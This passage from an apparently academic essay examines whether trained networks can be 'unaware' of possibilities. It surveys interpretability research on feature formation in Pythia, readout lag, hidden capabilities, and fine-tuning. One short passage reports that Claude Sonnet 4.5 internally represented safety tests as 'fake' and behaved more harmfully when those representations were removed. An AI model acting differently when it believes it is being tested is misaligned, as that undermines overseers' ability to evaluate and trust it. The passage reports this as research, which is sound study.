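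The penalty can also make a weak feature look absent. Suppose the best direction for rebuilding the early activations has length a, and the feature's strength is 1 whenever it is active. Fitting then picks the length w that minimises (a − w)² + λw, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a feature with a true length of 0.15 gets a norm of zero.

For this reason, it helps to check the norms by another method. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained probes to predict whether each feature in a dictionary of 6,144 was active, using one checkpoint's activations at a time. Across checkpoints, the correlation between a feature's norm and its probe's error averaged −0.87, so probes were generally more accurate when norms were higher. A norm near zero is therefore decent evidence that the network did not yet encode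 the feature, though the correlation was weaker for some features than for others.

### From single words to grammar

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model, from the random starting weights to training step 143,000. Ge and colleagues used 32 of them, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

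Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed before training began, mostly as detectors of particular tokens. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of this second group lasted through more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

The model's predictions improved fastest before step 1,000, when few features were forming. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens, and found that the model had learned both early. It had therefore improved by changing its probabilities, apparently without forming many new features. Later improvement came with new features. Similarly, in the small networks that learned addition, the readout improved first and the hidden features changed later.

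More complex features tended to form later. Features that depend on the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeated token and help predict that whatever followed it last time will follow it again, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the tendency was moderate. Across 100 random features, the correlation between a language model's rating of a feature's complexity and the time at which the feature peaked was 0.31.

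Some of these features also affected the output. To continue "The teachers near the desk" correctly, a model has to choose "are", which agrees with "teachers" rather than "desk". In the smaller Pythia model, features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the phrase between noun and verb formed later. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's choice of verb. These features therefore meet the requirement that a growth in awareness changes at least some forecasts.

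*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also uses subject-verb agreement as its main test. It studies three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The Pythia checkpoints come from after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The test sentences come in pairs that differ only in the verb, such as "The octopi have" and "The octopi has". Pythia chose the correct verb about half the time at the first checkpoint, no better than guessing, and over 90 percent of the time by 4 billion tokens.

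Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know which features caused this improvement. They estimated how much the score would drop if they set a feature's strength to zero at a given checkpoint, and called this the feature's indirect effect. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. A feature that matters equally at all three later checkpoints would get about a third for each. These are some of the features that mattered most in Pythia:

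| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| The word or word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied on detectors for particular words and word endings, and later on detectors for whole grammatical classes. This shift continued between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but it would not have been visible from the model's answers alone, because accuracy on the test hardly changed.

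It isn't obvious that a detector for plural nouns about people counts as awareness growth, because it groups words that the network could already tell apart, which is the reverse of refinement. A defender of Fodor might call it a combination of old detectors. But a general detector may also cover nouns with unfamiliar endings, which would let the network do something that a list of familiar endings wouldn't.

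The trend also has exceptions. In OLMo, a detector for nouns made from verbs mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints, after 4 billion tokens, while in Pythia a similar detector mattered mostly at the end. In BLOOM, features for single languages tended to give way to features that several languages share. But one detector of plural nouns already covered all six tested languages at 6 billion tokens and became much less important later.

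The detector for "man" mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at 286 billion. Someone who compared only the last two checkpoints might conclude that the model had just acquired it. But the shares measure how much the test depends on a feature, and a feature can be present without the test depending on it. When Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time from Pythia, indirect effects predicted which checkpoint the removal would damage more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation for decoder norms was 0.79 overall, and only 0.32 on one test that compared the two earliest checkpoints. Indirect effects are therefore better for measuring which features a network uses, and decoder norms for measuring which features it encodes.

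### What depends on the dictionary

The features a crosscoder finds can depend on the size of its dictionary. In their largest dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text. Each existed for a different part of training, with no overlap, as if each replaced the last. Smaller dictionaries had fewer of these features in total, but at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, dictionaries of every size had about one. The researchers think that the feature's activity changes subtly during training and that a large dictionary has room to list the versions separately. If so, counting each new entry as a growth in awareness would count the same concept several times.

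The choice of checkpoints also affects when features appear to form. He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the readout weights of Pythia and of a newer model, OLMo-2-7B. Many features in Pythia peaked early and then decayed, but few in OLMo-2 did. Since OLMo-2 has no very early checkpoints, they refitted the crosscoder for Pythia-1B using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards. In the new dictionary, 91 percent of features peaked at the first checkpoint and never fell below half their peak. Anyone who had only these checkpoints would conclude that Pythia had most of its readout features from the beginning. But OLMo-2's features mostly peaked late, so the missing checkpoints could not explain the whole difference between the models.

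Two dictionaries fitted to the same activations from different random starting values will usually share only some of their features. Bayazit and colleagues fitted each crosscoder three times and found that all three versions rebuilt the activations about equally well, but they may still contain different features, since the same activity can be split up in many ways. The broad timeline seems more robust than the individual features. Ge and colleagues saw features begin to form around step 1,000 in two further Pythia models trained from other random weights, and in a version of GPT-2.

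A feature that is missing from a dictionary may still be in the network. The dictionaries of Ge and colleagues accounted for roughly 80 to 90 percent of the variation in the activations, and a rare feature could easily be in the rest. Bayazit and colleagues measured how much worse Pythia predicted text when they replaced its activations with a dictionary's reconstructions. The loss rose by 0.03 at the earliest of three checkpoints and by 0.54 at the last. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.54 means the model typically gave the correct next token about 40 percent less probability. The early model predicted badly anyway, which explains part of the difference, but the dictionary still left out much of what the final model used.

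Finding a new feature is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a feature is strong late in training but has a norm near zero early on, and a probe can't decode it from the early activations, the network has probably gained something. If no such feature turns up, the researcher may have used the wrong dictionary.

### Whether fine-tuning adds features

After pretraining, a language model already has many features, so any new behaviour that fine-tuning produces could come from connecting them differently. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem shows that fine-tuning can add a feature to a small network, but not that it usually does so in a language model.

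Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of reuse in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. They collected its solutions to 300 problems and had another language model mark each instance of backtracking. They averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each instance and subtracted the average over the solutions in general. The difference is a steering vector, which they could add to a model's activations while it wrote.

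They computed the vector twice, once from the reasoning model and once by running the same solutions through the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is high for a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding either to the base model did not. The base model already encoded something about the moments before backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have made the later layers respond to it.

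Ward and colleagues could not say what the vector represents. It does not directly raise the score of "wait" or "but", so it is probably more abstract than a preference for those words. It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and some backtracking occurs without it. They suggest it is one of several signals. Because they studied one model, they call their result an existence proof. Their method started from a pattern that the base model could supply, so it could show the reasoning model reusing a base-model feature but would not have found a feature that only the reasoning model had.

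Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much fine-tuning changed the activations of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, solve school mathematics problems, refuse harmful requests, and call software tools. At three layers, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder that Google had fitted to the original model. The cosine similarity between the resulting feature strengths was as low as 0.557, at layer 22 of the copy that judged sentences (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). It was 0.874 at layer 7 of the same copy.

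The features can change this much while the activations stay almost the same because the autoencoder sets any feature below its threshold to zero. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their levels from 1.05 and 0.95 to 0.95 and 1.05. The cosine between these pairs of levels is 0.995, but the feature strengths go from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), and their cosine is 0. The low score would then exaggerate the change.

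The high score can also be misleading. Suppose the activations for every input share a component of length 10 and also have a component of length 2 that depends on the input. If fine-tuning rotated the second component by 90 degrees and left the first unchanged, the cosine would be 100/104, or about 0.96. So a cosine of 0.96 is compatible with large changes in everything the network uses to distinguish inputs.

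Neither score can identify a new feature, because the dictionary was made before fine-tuning and would lack any feature that fine-tuning added. A new feature would show up only as spurious changes in old features or in the part of the activations that the dictionary can't rebuild. Chopra takes the low scores as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs many features, including some unrelated to the task, and notes that features for computer code made up 40 percent of the disrupted features at layer 22 of the copy that judged sentences. But that is four features out of ten, so the percentage could easily be due to chance. The proportions also changed with the size of the dictionary. For the copy that called tools, the share of disrupted features that Chopra classed as incidental fell from 42.5 percent with the smallest dictionary to 12 percent with the largest.

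Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, did without a dictionary. They compared four base models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to versions fine-tuned for reasoning. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence in a model's solution, compressed them to a short list of numbers z_t, and fitted a model in which the network switches between a few modes. Each mode s has its own rule for getting from one sentence to the next:

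z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

The fine-tuned versions had more distinctive patterns of switching in all four pairs. On a measure that is 0 when every switch is equally likely, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in the smallest pair and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the largest. The number of modes in regular use about doubled in two pairs but rose only from 4.60 to 4.65 in the Llama pair. Despite the paper's title, the modes did not become more persistent in every pair. Each model wrote its own solutions, so part of the difference between models may come from differences in the text. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same text through both models.

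Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, strengthens modes the base model already has, because it favours strategies that stay coherent over many sentences. This would agree with Ward and colleagues, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't apply directly to three of the four reasoning models, which learned mainly by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

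The two studies appear to disagree about what a base model can do when its activations are changed. Ward and colleagues could not make their base model backtrack by adding a steering vector. Harrasse and colleagues repeatedly nudged a base model's activations towards the switching patterns of its reasoning version, and it did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. Both results could be right, since the steering vector is a fixed direction, while Harrasse and colleagues adjusted the activations as the solution developed. The studies also used different measures, as Ward and colleagues counted words that signal backtracking and Harrasse and colleagues counted correct answers. If a base model can solve a harder problem with its weights unchanged, it already had at least part of the ability, although the nudges also carry information from the reasoning model.

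These three studies make reuse plausible, but none of them could have found a new feature. One could look for new features by fitting a single crosscoder to activations from before and after fine-tuning, as researchers have already done for models trained to chat. For the Chicken network, one would use the copies from before and after fine-tuning on games against always-daring counterparts, and look for a feature whose relative decoder norm is close to 1. If a probe trained to detect that feature in the old copy succeeded, fine-tuning had reused something the old copy already encoded. If the probe failed despite having enough training examples, and this held for crosscoders fitted from several random starts, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had added the feature.

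## Experiments on what a network encodes but does not use

If a probe can decode something from a network's activations but it doesn't affect the network's outputs, the network encodes more than it expresses. Researchers have found this gap in models that generate images and models that generate text, and in some experiments they measured how long it lasted.

### Asking for a small blue circle

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives an early and clear example. It trained diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, 2,048 of each, but no small blue circles. Each image came with numbers giving the circle's size and its amounts of red, green and blue. The experiment tested whether the model would draw a small blue circle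 when given the right numbers. A separate classifier identified the size and color of each result.

What the models drew at first depended on which difference was easier to see. When size varied more visibly than color, the models learned size first, and a request for a small blue circle produced a small red one. Later in training, the drawings suddenly began to turn blue. Park and colleagues suspected that the models had gained the ability to combine the two properties at this point, even though many drawings were still wrong. To check, they took checkpoints from five training runs, left the weights alone, and tried three ways of getting a small blue circle:

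- **Ordinary prompting.** They gave the model numbers like those in its training data. In these runs, "blue" was a weak blue such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
- **Overprompting.** They exaggerated the color, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- **Latent intervention.** The network turns the numbers into an internal vector h. They added a multiple of the part of h that stands for blue and subtracted a multiple of the part that stands for large:

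h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

With ordinary prompting, the network drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps in some runs, but never did so reliably in the others. Overprompting and latent intervention produced them in all five runs, from about 6,000 steps.

Park and colleagues tried several color strengths and values of α and β, and for overprompting they kept the best score. A search like this can make a model look more capable than it is, but the same search failed at earlier checkpoints, so it can't have produced the ability by itself.

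The embedding module, a small part of the network, converts the input numbers into h. When they moved this module from a finished model into earlier checkpoints, ordinary prompting began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. So the last stage of training mostly connected ordinary requests to an ability the rest of the network already had.

The gap can also last. Park and colleagues trained a similar model on photographs of celebrities, including men with and without hats but women only without hats. The model never learned to produce women with hats when asked, even after 2 million training steps. With latent intervention, it could produce them from around 500,000 steps.

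These results bear on the dispute over whether someone who has conceived of the parts has conceived of every combination of them. The circle models were trained on both "blue" and "small" from the start, but for thousands of steps no method that Park and colleagues tried could get them to combine the two. So these networks had to learn the combination separately. The tasks are very simple, though, and Park and colleagues say further studies are needed to see how far the findings apply to real data.

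### From hidden state to word

In a language model, the readout could play the part that the embedding module played for the circles, except that it comes at the end of the network instead of the beginning. It has a row of weights w_v for each token v. The token's score, or logit, comes from multiplying this row by the final hidden state h, number by number, and adding up:

ℓ_v = h · w_v

He and colleagues point out that training changes both factors. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

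Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. Someone who sees only the scores can't separate them.

Suppose that a hidden state has just two numbers, (3, 1) after a plural subject and (3, −1) after a singular one, and that the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (−0.2, 0). Then "are" scores 0.6 below "is" in both cases, so the model always chooses "is" and is right half the time. A probe would learn to use the second number and would always be right. If training changes the difference between the rows to (−0.2, 1), "are" scores 0.4 above "is" after a plural subject and 1.6 below it after a singular one. The model now always chooses correctly, although its hidden states are the same as before.

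He and colleagues measured both quantities in the Pythia models. The test prompts stop just before a word that has to agree with an earlier one, and the model is right if it scores the correct form above the incorrect one. These are some of the accuracies, where 0.50 is chance:

| Model and prompt | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 512 | Own choice, step 2,000 | Own choice, end of training |
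|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

At step 512, a probe could usually tell whether the subject was singular or plural, while the models performed at or below chance. For the simplest sentences, this gap had closed by step 2,000, within the first 2 percent of training. For sentences with a relative clause, it never closed completely. There was no such gap for "herself" and "himself", where the probe and the models improved together.

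He and colleagues also tried readout swaps, in which they passed a hidden state from one checkpoint through the readout of another. With hidden states from step 512, no readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better than chance on the simple sentences. Later readouts sometimes helped predict ordinary text. Hidden states from step 256 gave the correct next token about 4.5 times as much probability, on average, with the readout from step 1,000 as with their own. But only 2.3 percent of that test text was in English, and on the English part this swap made predictions worse.

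The example of the hidden state that prefers "is" with its own readout and "are" with the final one is also weaker evidence than it looks. Across all 320 such prompts, the Pythia-1B hidden states from step 1,000 gave the right verb 80 percent of the time with their own readout and 92.5 percent with the final readout. He et al. then rotated the final readout as a whole to match the earlier one as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. The gain therefore depended on the final readout's orientation and may not reflect a better arrangement of the words relative to each other. The probes are better evidence that the information was there early.

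He and colleagues then asked when the readout changes most. They combined six measures, such as how far the directions of its features turn between checkpoints. In all three Pythia models, the measures peaked together between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. The peak fell in this window for 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted. In OLMo-2-7B the peak came at a similar fraction of training, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Researchers who use a model's outputs to date a new ability in this early period may therefore be dating a change in the readout.

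### Changing only the readout's learning rate

If the readout lags because it learns too slowly, speeding it up should shrink the gap. To test this, He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. The models started from the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the usual rate, the usual rate, or four times the usual rate. A fourth run kept the usual rate but halved the warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises to its full value.

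The readout's features peaked earlier when the readout learned faster. The median feature peaked at step 128 in the slow run, at step 64 in the normal run, and at step 32 in the fast run. Halving the warmup didn't change this.

To measure the gap, they used a probe to predict which of four frequency classes, from rare to frequent, the next token would belong to, and compared its prediction with the class of the token the model chose. Early in training, the gap was largest in the slow run and smallest in the fast one. It closed by step 2,048 in the slow run and by step 1,024 in all the others. The slow run's hidden states at step 256 worked best with the readout from step 512, while in the fast run each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with that checkpoint's own readout.

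The fast run predicted text much better than the others early on, but by the end the runs were almost equal. So the learning rate of one part of the network can affect when the network begins to express something, with little effect on how well it eventually predicts.

The experiment has limits. He and colleagues trained each model once, and the readout made up about 42 percent of the weights, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B. A faster readout also changes how the hidden states develop, so the runs differ in more than the readout. Word frequency also seems very different from the hypotheses that theories of unawareness describe.

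### Answers that a finished model never gives

The gap isn't confined to early training. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for it in finished models, using questions with short factual answers. They define knowledge in terms of ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and let S be a way of scoring answers:

K = share of pairs in which S(correct answer) > S(incorrect answer)

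In one example, the researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. They compared two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four incorrect ones, including "BMW", which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added it to the list. Scoring each answer by the probability that the model would write it ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Scoring by the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked ranked five correctly, and a probe on the model's hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

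Gekhman and colleagues call the probe's score internal and the first two scores external, because anyone can calculate those two from the model's output probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The internal score ranked answers better for every model and type of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, partly because Llama's own true-or-false judgments were fairly accurate.

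In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking will sometimes put the correct answer first when there are few incorrect ones. The model answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly when it chose the most likely next token at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7 percent when the probe chose from the 1,000 samples, and would have reached 32 percent if the correct answer had been added to them.

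The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because putting the correct answer on the list supplies part of the information. Picking out someone's spouse takes about 10 bits from a list of 1,000 names and about 33 bits from the 8.2 billion people alive. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, a network could be 10 or 33 bits short of an answer, and the ranking test doesn't distinguish these cases. The definition also refers to every possible external score, but the study tested only three, so a better way of questioning the model might close more of the gap.

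Other researchers had found signs of the same thing. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues had already improved a model's performance by using a probe to choose among 30 answers that the model generated.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A concept can be missing from a model's output and still affect it. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations h_ℓ at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

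J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the activations at layer ℓ by J_ℓ, then applying the normalization and the model's readout, gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that those activations would tend to make the model output, on average across many contexts.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

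Anthropic reports that these representations affect what the model does. For example, when the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked representations of this kind, the model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but it could no longer do more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the situation as a test. Removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behavior that the model had not otherwise shown.

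A network can encode information without using it, or use information without saying so. At step 512, the network encodes the subject's number but doesn't use it, at least to choose between two verb forms. The model does use "fake" without saying so, and "fake" may affect what the model does more than many of the words it writes. Information used this way is easy to classify in theories of unawareness, because an agent can consider a possibility without mentioning it.

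The lens gives only a partial list of such concepts. It covers only those that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### What the input alone can add

Freezing a network's weights fixes its response to every input, but a longer or different input may still lead to behavior that a shorter one didn't.

In the simplest kind of change, the input brings out something already in the weights. Overprompting is an example, since the exaggerated blue gave the model no information about how to combine color and size. Park and colleagues mention another, in which language models did badly on several tasks in the BIG-Bench benchmark but much better when researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning. That prompt may do more than bring out an ability, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next one, which gives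 the model more computation.

The input can also supply information that the weights can't have contained. He and colleagues gave the fully trained Pythia-6.9B 2,000 prompts made of random nouns, such as "lemon burner lemon burner lemon". The model scored the correct next noun, here "burner", above a noun that wasn't in the prompt 98 percent of the time, and above every other token in its vocabulary 70 percent of the time. Since the nouns were random, the model must have got the pairing from the prompt, but it learned the rule of repeating whatever followed last time in training.

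It is unclear whether this counts as awareness growth, since the new link is between two familiar words. Karni and Vierø would class it with the bowls of water and yellow fever, as something that was conceivable all along. In the ordinary sense of "conceive", the model had presumably never considered that "burner" would follow "lemon", which it now predicts. But the possibility was hardly hidden from it, since a language model gives some probability to every token after every text.

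A more interesting change would be a rearrangement of the activations, so that the frozen network comes to distinguish situations that it treated alike at the start of a text. For the Chicken network, one could give it longer and longer records of a counterpart's games, and train a probe at each length to tell a counterpart who always dares from a best-responder. If the probe succeeded only on long records, the short ones may lack the necessary evidence, or the network may need many examples before its activations separate the two types. To tell these explanations apart, the short records must already contain enough evidence to identify the counterpart, such as a single dare against a policy of daring back, which rules out a best-responder. If a probe couldn't find the difference after one such dare but could after ten, the longer input would have changed how the network represents the counterpart.

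Even then, the change would last only as long as the record stayed in the input. The next game would begin with the same weights, and without the record the network would again treat the two types alike. By contrast, Franke and de Jager's Bo Peep would presumably still have the car in mind after Jack Horner had left. A distinction that a network gains through a change in its weights is available for every later input.

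### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Critics of probing say that a probe may find information unrelated to how the network works. This objection has two versions, which need different answers.

One is that the probe does the work itself. A classifier with enough labeled examples can learn a task from almost any rich description of the input, including the activations of an untrained network. He and colleagues used several controls for this:

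- They trained the same probe on the untrained network. If it already does well, its later success doesn't show that training added anything.
- They shuffled the labels. A probe that still does well must be fitting noise.
- They trained a probe on the words of the prompt alone, and another on random numbers.
- They kept prompts that share a noun together, so that the probe usually couldn't succeed by remembering particular nouns.

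The agreement results in the table hold up fairly well, since most of the probes on untrained networks were close to chance. Some other results don't, including one from He and colleagues, who also tested whether models could say which of two numbers is greater. At the end of training the probe was almost perfect, while Pythia-6.9B chose the right number only 63 percent of the time. But the probe already reached 86 percent on the untrained network. It had probably learned a rough value for each number from the identity of its token, so the test doesn't show that the model ever encoded the comparison.

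Small choices in how researchers split the data can also change a probe's results. He and colleagues trained probes to sort the readout's rows into 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals, and at first the probes seemed to work for all 35. They then kept variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", from being split between the training and test data. Performance on one category fell to chance and stayed there, so the earlier success on that category had come entirely from the variants.

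Gekhman and colleagues had to rule out a different shortcut. A probe that labels single answers as true or false might only detect how uncertain the model is about the question. That wouldn't help their probe, which had to rank answers to the same question.

The other version of the objection is that the information is there but the network doesn't use it. The controls above don't answer this, because they concern only the probe. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens. He and colleagues did this for the verb-agreement task in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. When they removed eight feature directions from the hidden states, which made up at most 1 percent of the states' length, the model's accuracy fell from 78 percent to 50 percent, so the model was using those directions by then. The same hidden states allowed a cleaner test than most,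 because the last hidden state feeds only into the readout. If the readout doesn't separate "is" from "are", nothing later in the network can do so for that word.

An intervention that adds a vector to a network's activations may create a state that no input would ever produce, and the result then shows what the network could be made to do. This is a reason to give more weight to overprompting than to latent intervention, even though both worked from about the same training step, because overprompting supplied the exaggerated colors through the ordinary input. Those colors were still more extreme than any in the training data.

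Probes can also miss information that a network encodes. He and colleagues used linear probes on only the last hidden state, so they could have missed information encoded nonlinearly or elsewhere in the network. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a distinction, and so is a missing entry in a dictionary of features.

### Awareness, dormant awareness or neither

A network can encode a distinction without being aware of it. He and colleagues gave models short stories in which one person hands something to another. Before the model had been trained, a probe could already tell which of the two names belonged to the recipient with 92 percent accuracy. An untrained network isn't aware of givers and recipients. The probe learned the distinction from labels that the researchers supplied.

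A network can be aware of more than its ordinary outputs show, because awareness only has to make a difference in some situations. From about step 6,000, the circle models would draw a small blue circle if the request was emphatic enough. They could already produce the combination, but something in how they handled ordinary requests prevented it, rather like the filter that kept Bo Peep from thinking of the car. "Dormant awareness" seems a fair name for this.

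A possibility should be called dormant only if some input can bring it into use without supplying its content and without any change to the weights. By this standard, the subject's number at step 512 was probably not even dormant. No readout from another intermediate checkpoint could express it on the simple sentences, and the model came to express it only after more training. This conclusion is provisional, because He and colleagues didn't search for unusual prompts that might have worked at step 512. The network was closer to the distinction between singular and plural than a network that encoded nothing of the kind, and it probably had less left to learn. Rule and Piantadosi's possession measure describes this kind of closeness, which isn't awareness.

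Hidden factual knowledge is different, because a model that wrongly answers "BMW" can represent "Volvo Buses" but gives it far too low a probability. If a better prompt or more reasoning led it to the right answer, that would look more like a logical update than like awareness growth. The strongest case for unawareness is an answer that never comes up in 1,000 attempts but that the model accepts as soon as someone mentions it, as Bo Peep did with the car. The case is weaker if the model still rejects the answer when asked about it and only the probe ranks it first.

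Suppose the Chicken network's activations distinguish a counterpart who always dares, but its forecast stays at 1 percent. Its only inputs are Alice's policy and the record, so nobody can mention the possibility to it without also giving it evidence. Researchers would instead have to strengthen the activation pattern that marks this type of counterpart. If the forecast for a policy of daring back then rose towards 100 percent, the later layers could already use the distinction. But unless an ordinary input had the same effect, Alice would be as badly prepared for the dare as if the network had encoded nothing.

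## Whether unawareness can be ascribed to a learned agent

Suppose the Chicken network sees a record of three dares against a policy of daring back, and still gives a fourth dare a 1 percent chance. One could say that it has never conceived of a counterpart who always dares, that it has conceived of such counterparts but dismisses them, or that it conceives of nothing and is just a calculation with a bad answer. Macé and colleagues use the language of unawareness when they warn that advanced AI systems may lack important hypotheses in their priors, but it isn't obvious that this language fits a trained network.

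### A state, a description or a mistake

A realist thinks that unawareness is a state inside the network. The best argument for this is that two networks can make the same forecasts today and still need different corrections. Imagine two copies of the Chicken network that both answer 1 percent whatever the record contains. In copy A, the last hidden layer has different activations after three dares than after three swerves, but the readout ignores the difference. In copy B, the difference disappears in the first layer. This can easily happen with ReLU units, because they output zero for sums of both −1 and −3. If the two records differ only in sums like these, the later layers of copy B receive the same input for both. Retraining the readout would correct copy A but not copy B, however many games the developers used.

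Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, separates lost distinctions from failed access in a similar way. Wu's main claim also helps the realist. A rule for updating credences explains how a learner's confidence moves among claims the learner already understands, but not how the learner came to understand them. Wu uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of someone who looks at cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule determines how their other beliefs should change as a result, but it doesn't explain how they got the idea of violet. If credences leave out something this important about a learner, unawareness could be a different state from low credence. But Wu is writing about how people come to understand causes, and the realist still has to say which facts about activations would count as such understanding in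 a network.

An economist can avoid that question by treating unawareness as a description that is justified if it predicts behaviour. Karni and Vierø already work this way, inferring credences from choices. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø model the beliefs an agent would have after seeing something she had thought impossible. They note in a footnote that these beliefs are the analyst's model of her behaviour, not beliefs she consciously holds.

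Researchers can apply this as-if approach to language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) collects sixteen answers about each case, three probability reports and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, and fits a hidden number to represent the model's belief. In one experiment, the researchers had a model write some reasoning, then replayed that reasoning before every question so that all the answers started from the same point. They used the reports and the decisions to predict each other. If one number predicts the answers well, it is reasonable to call it a belief, however the weights produce them. Similarly, it could be reasonable to call a model unaware if the single assumption that a possibility is missing from its list predicted many of its mistakes.

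The as-if view needs no theory of representation, and it is roughly how people ascribe unawareness to each other. Its weakness is that several descriptions often fit the same behaviour. A network whose forecast is stuck at 1 percent may lack the hypothesis, or it may have the hypothesis and give it almost no weight. Copies A and B also behave identically, so someone who holds the as-if view must either call them equally unaware or count what they would do after retraining as part of their behaviour. The second option is close to realism.

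A sceptic thinks that unawareness doesn't apply to networks. Bo Peep could remember the car but wasn't thinking about it, and the sceptic argues that a network has no such difference between considering and not considering. It calculates an answer to every input it can receive, including inputs its builders never imagined. On this view, calling a network "unaware" only means that its answers are poor for some inputs, and engineers already have plainer terms for that, such as gaps in the training data. De Canson notes that a few philosophers doubt the notion even for people, and argue that awareness growth is much rarer than others assume or never happens.

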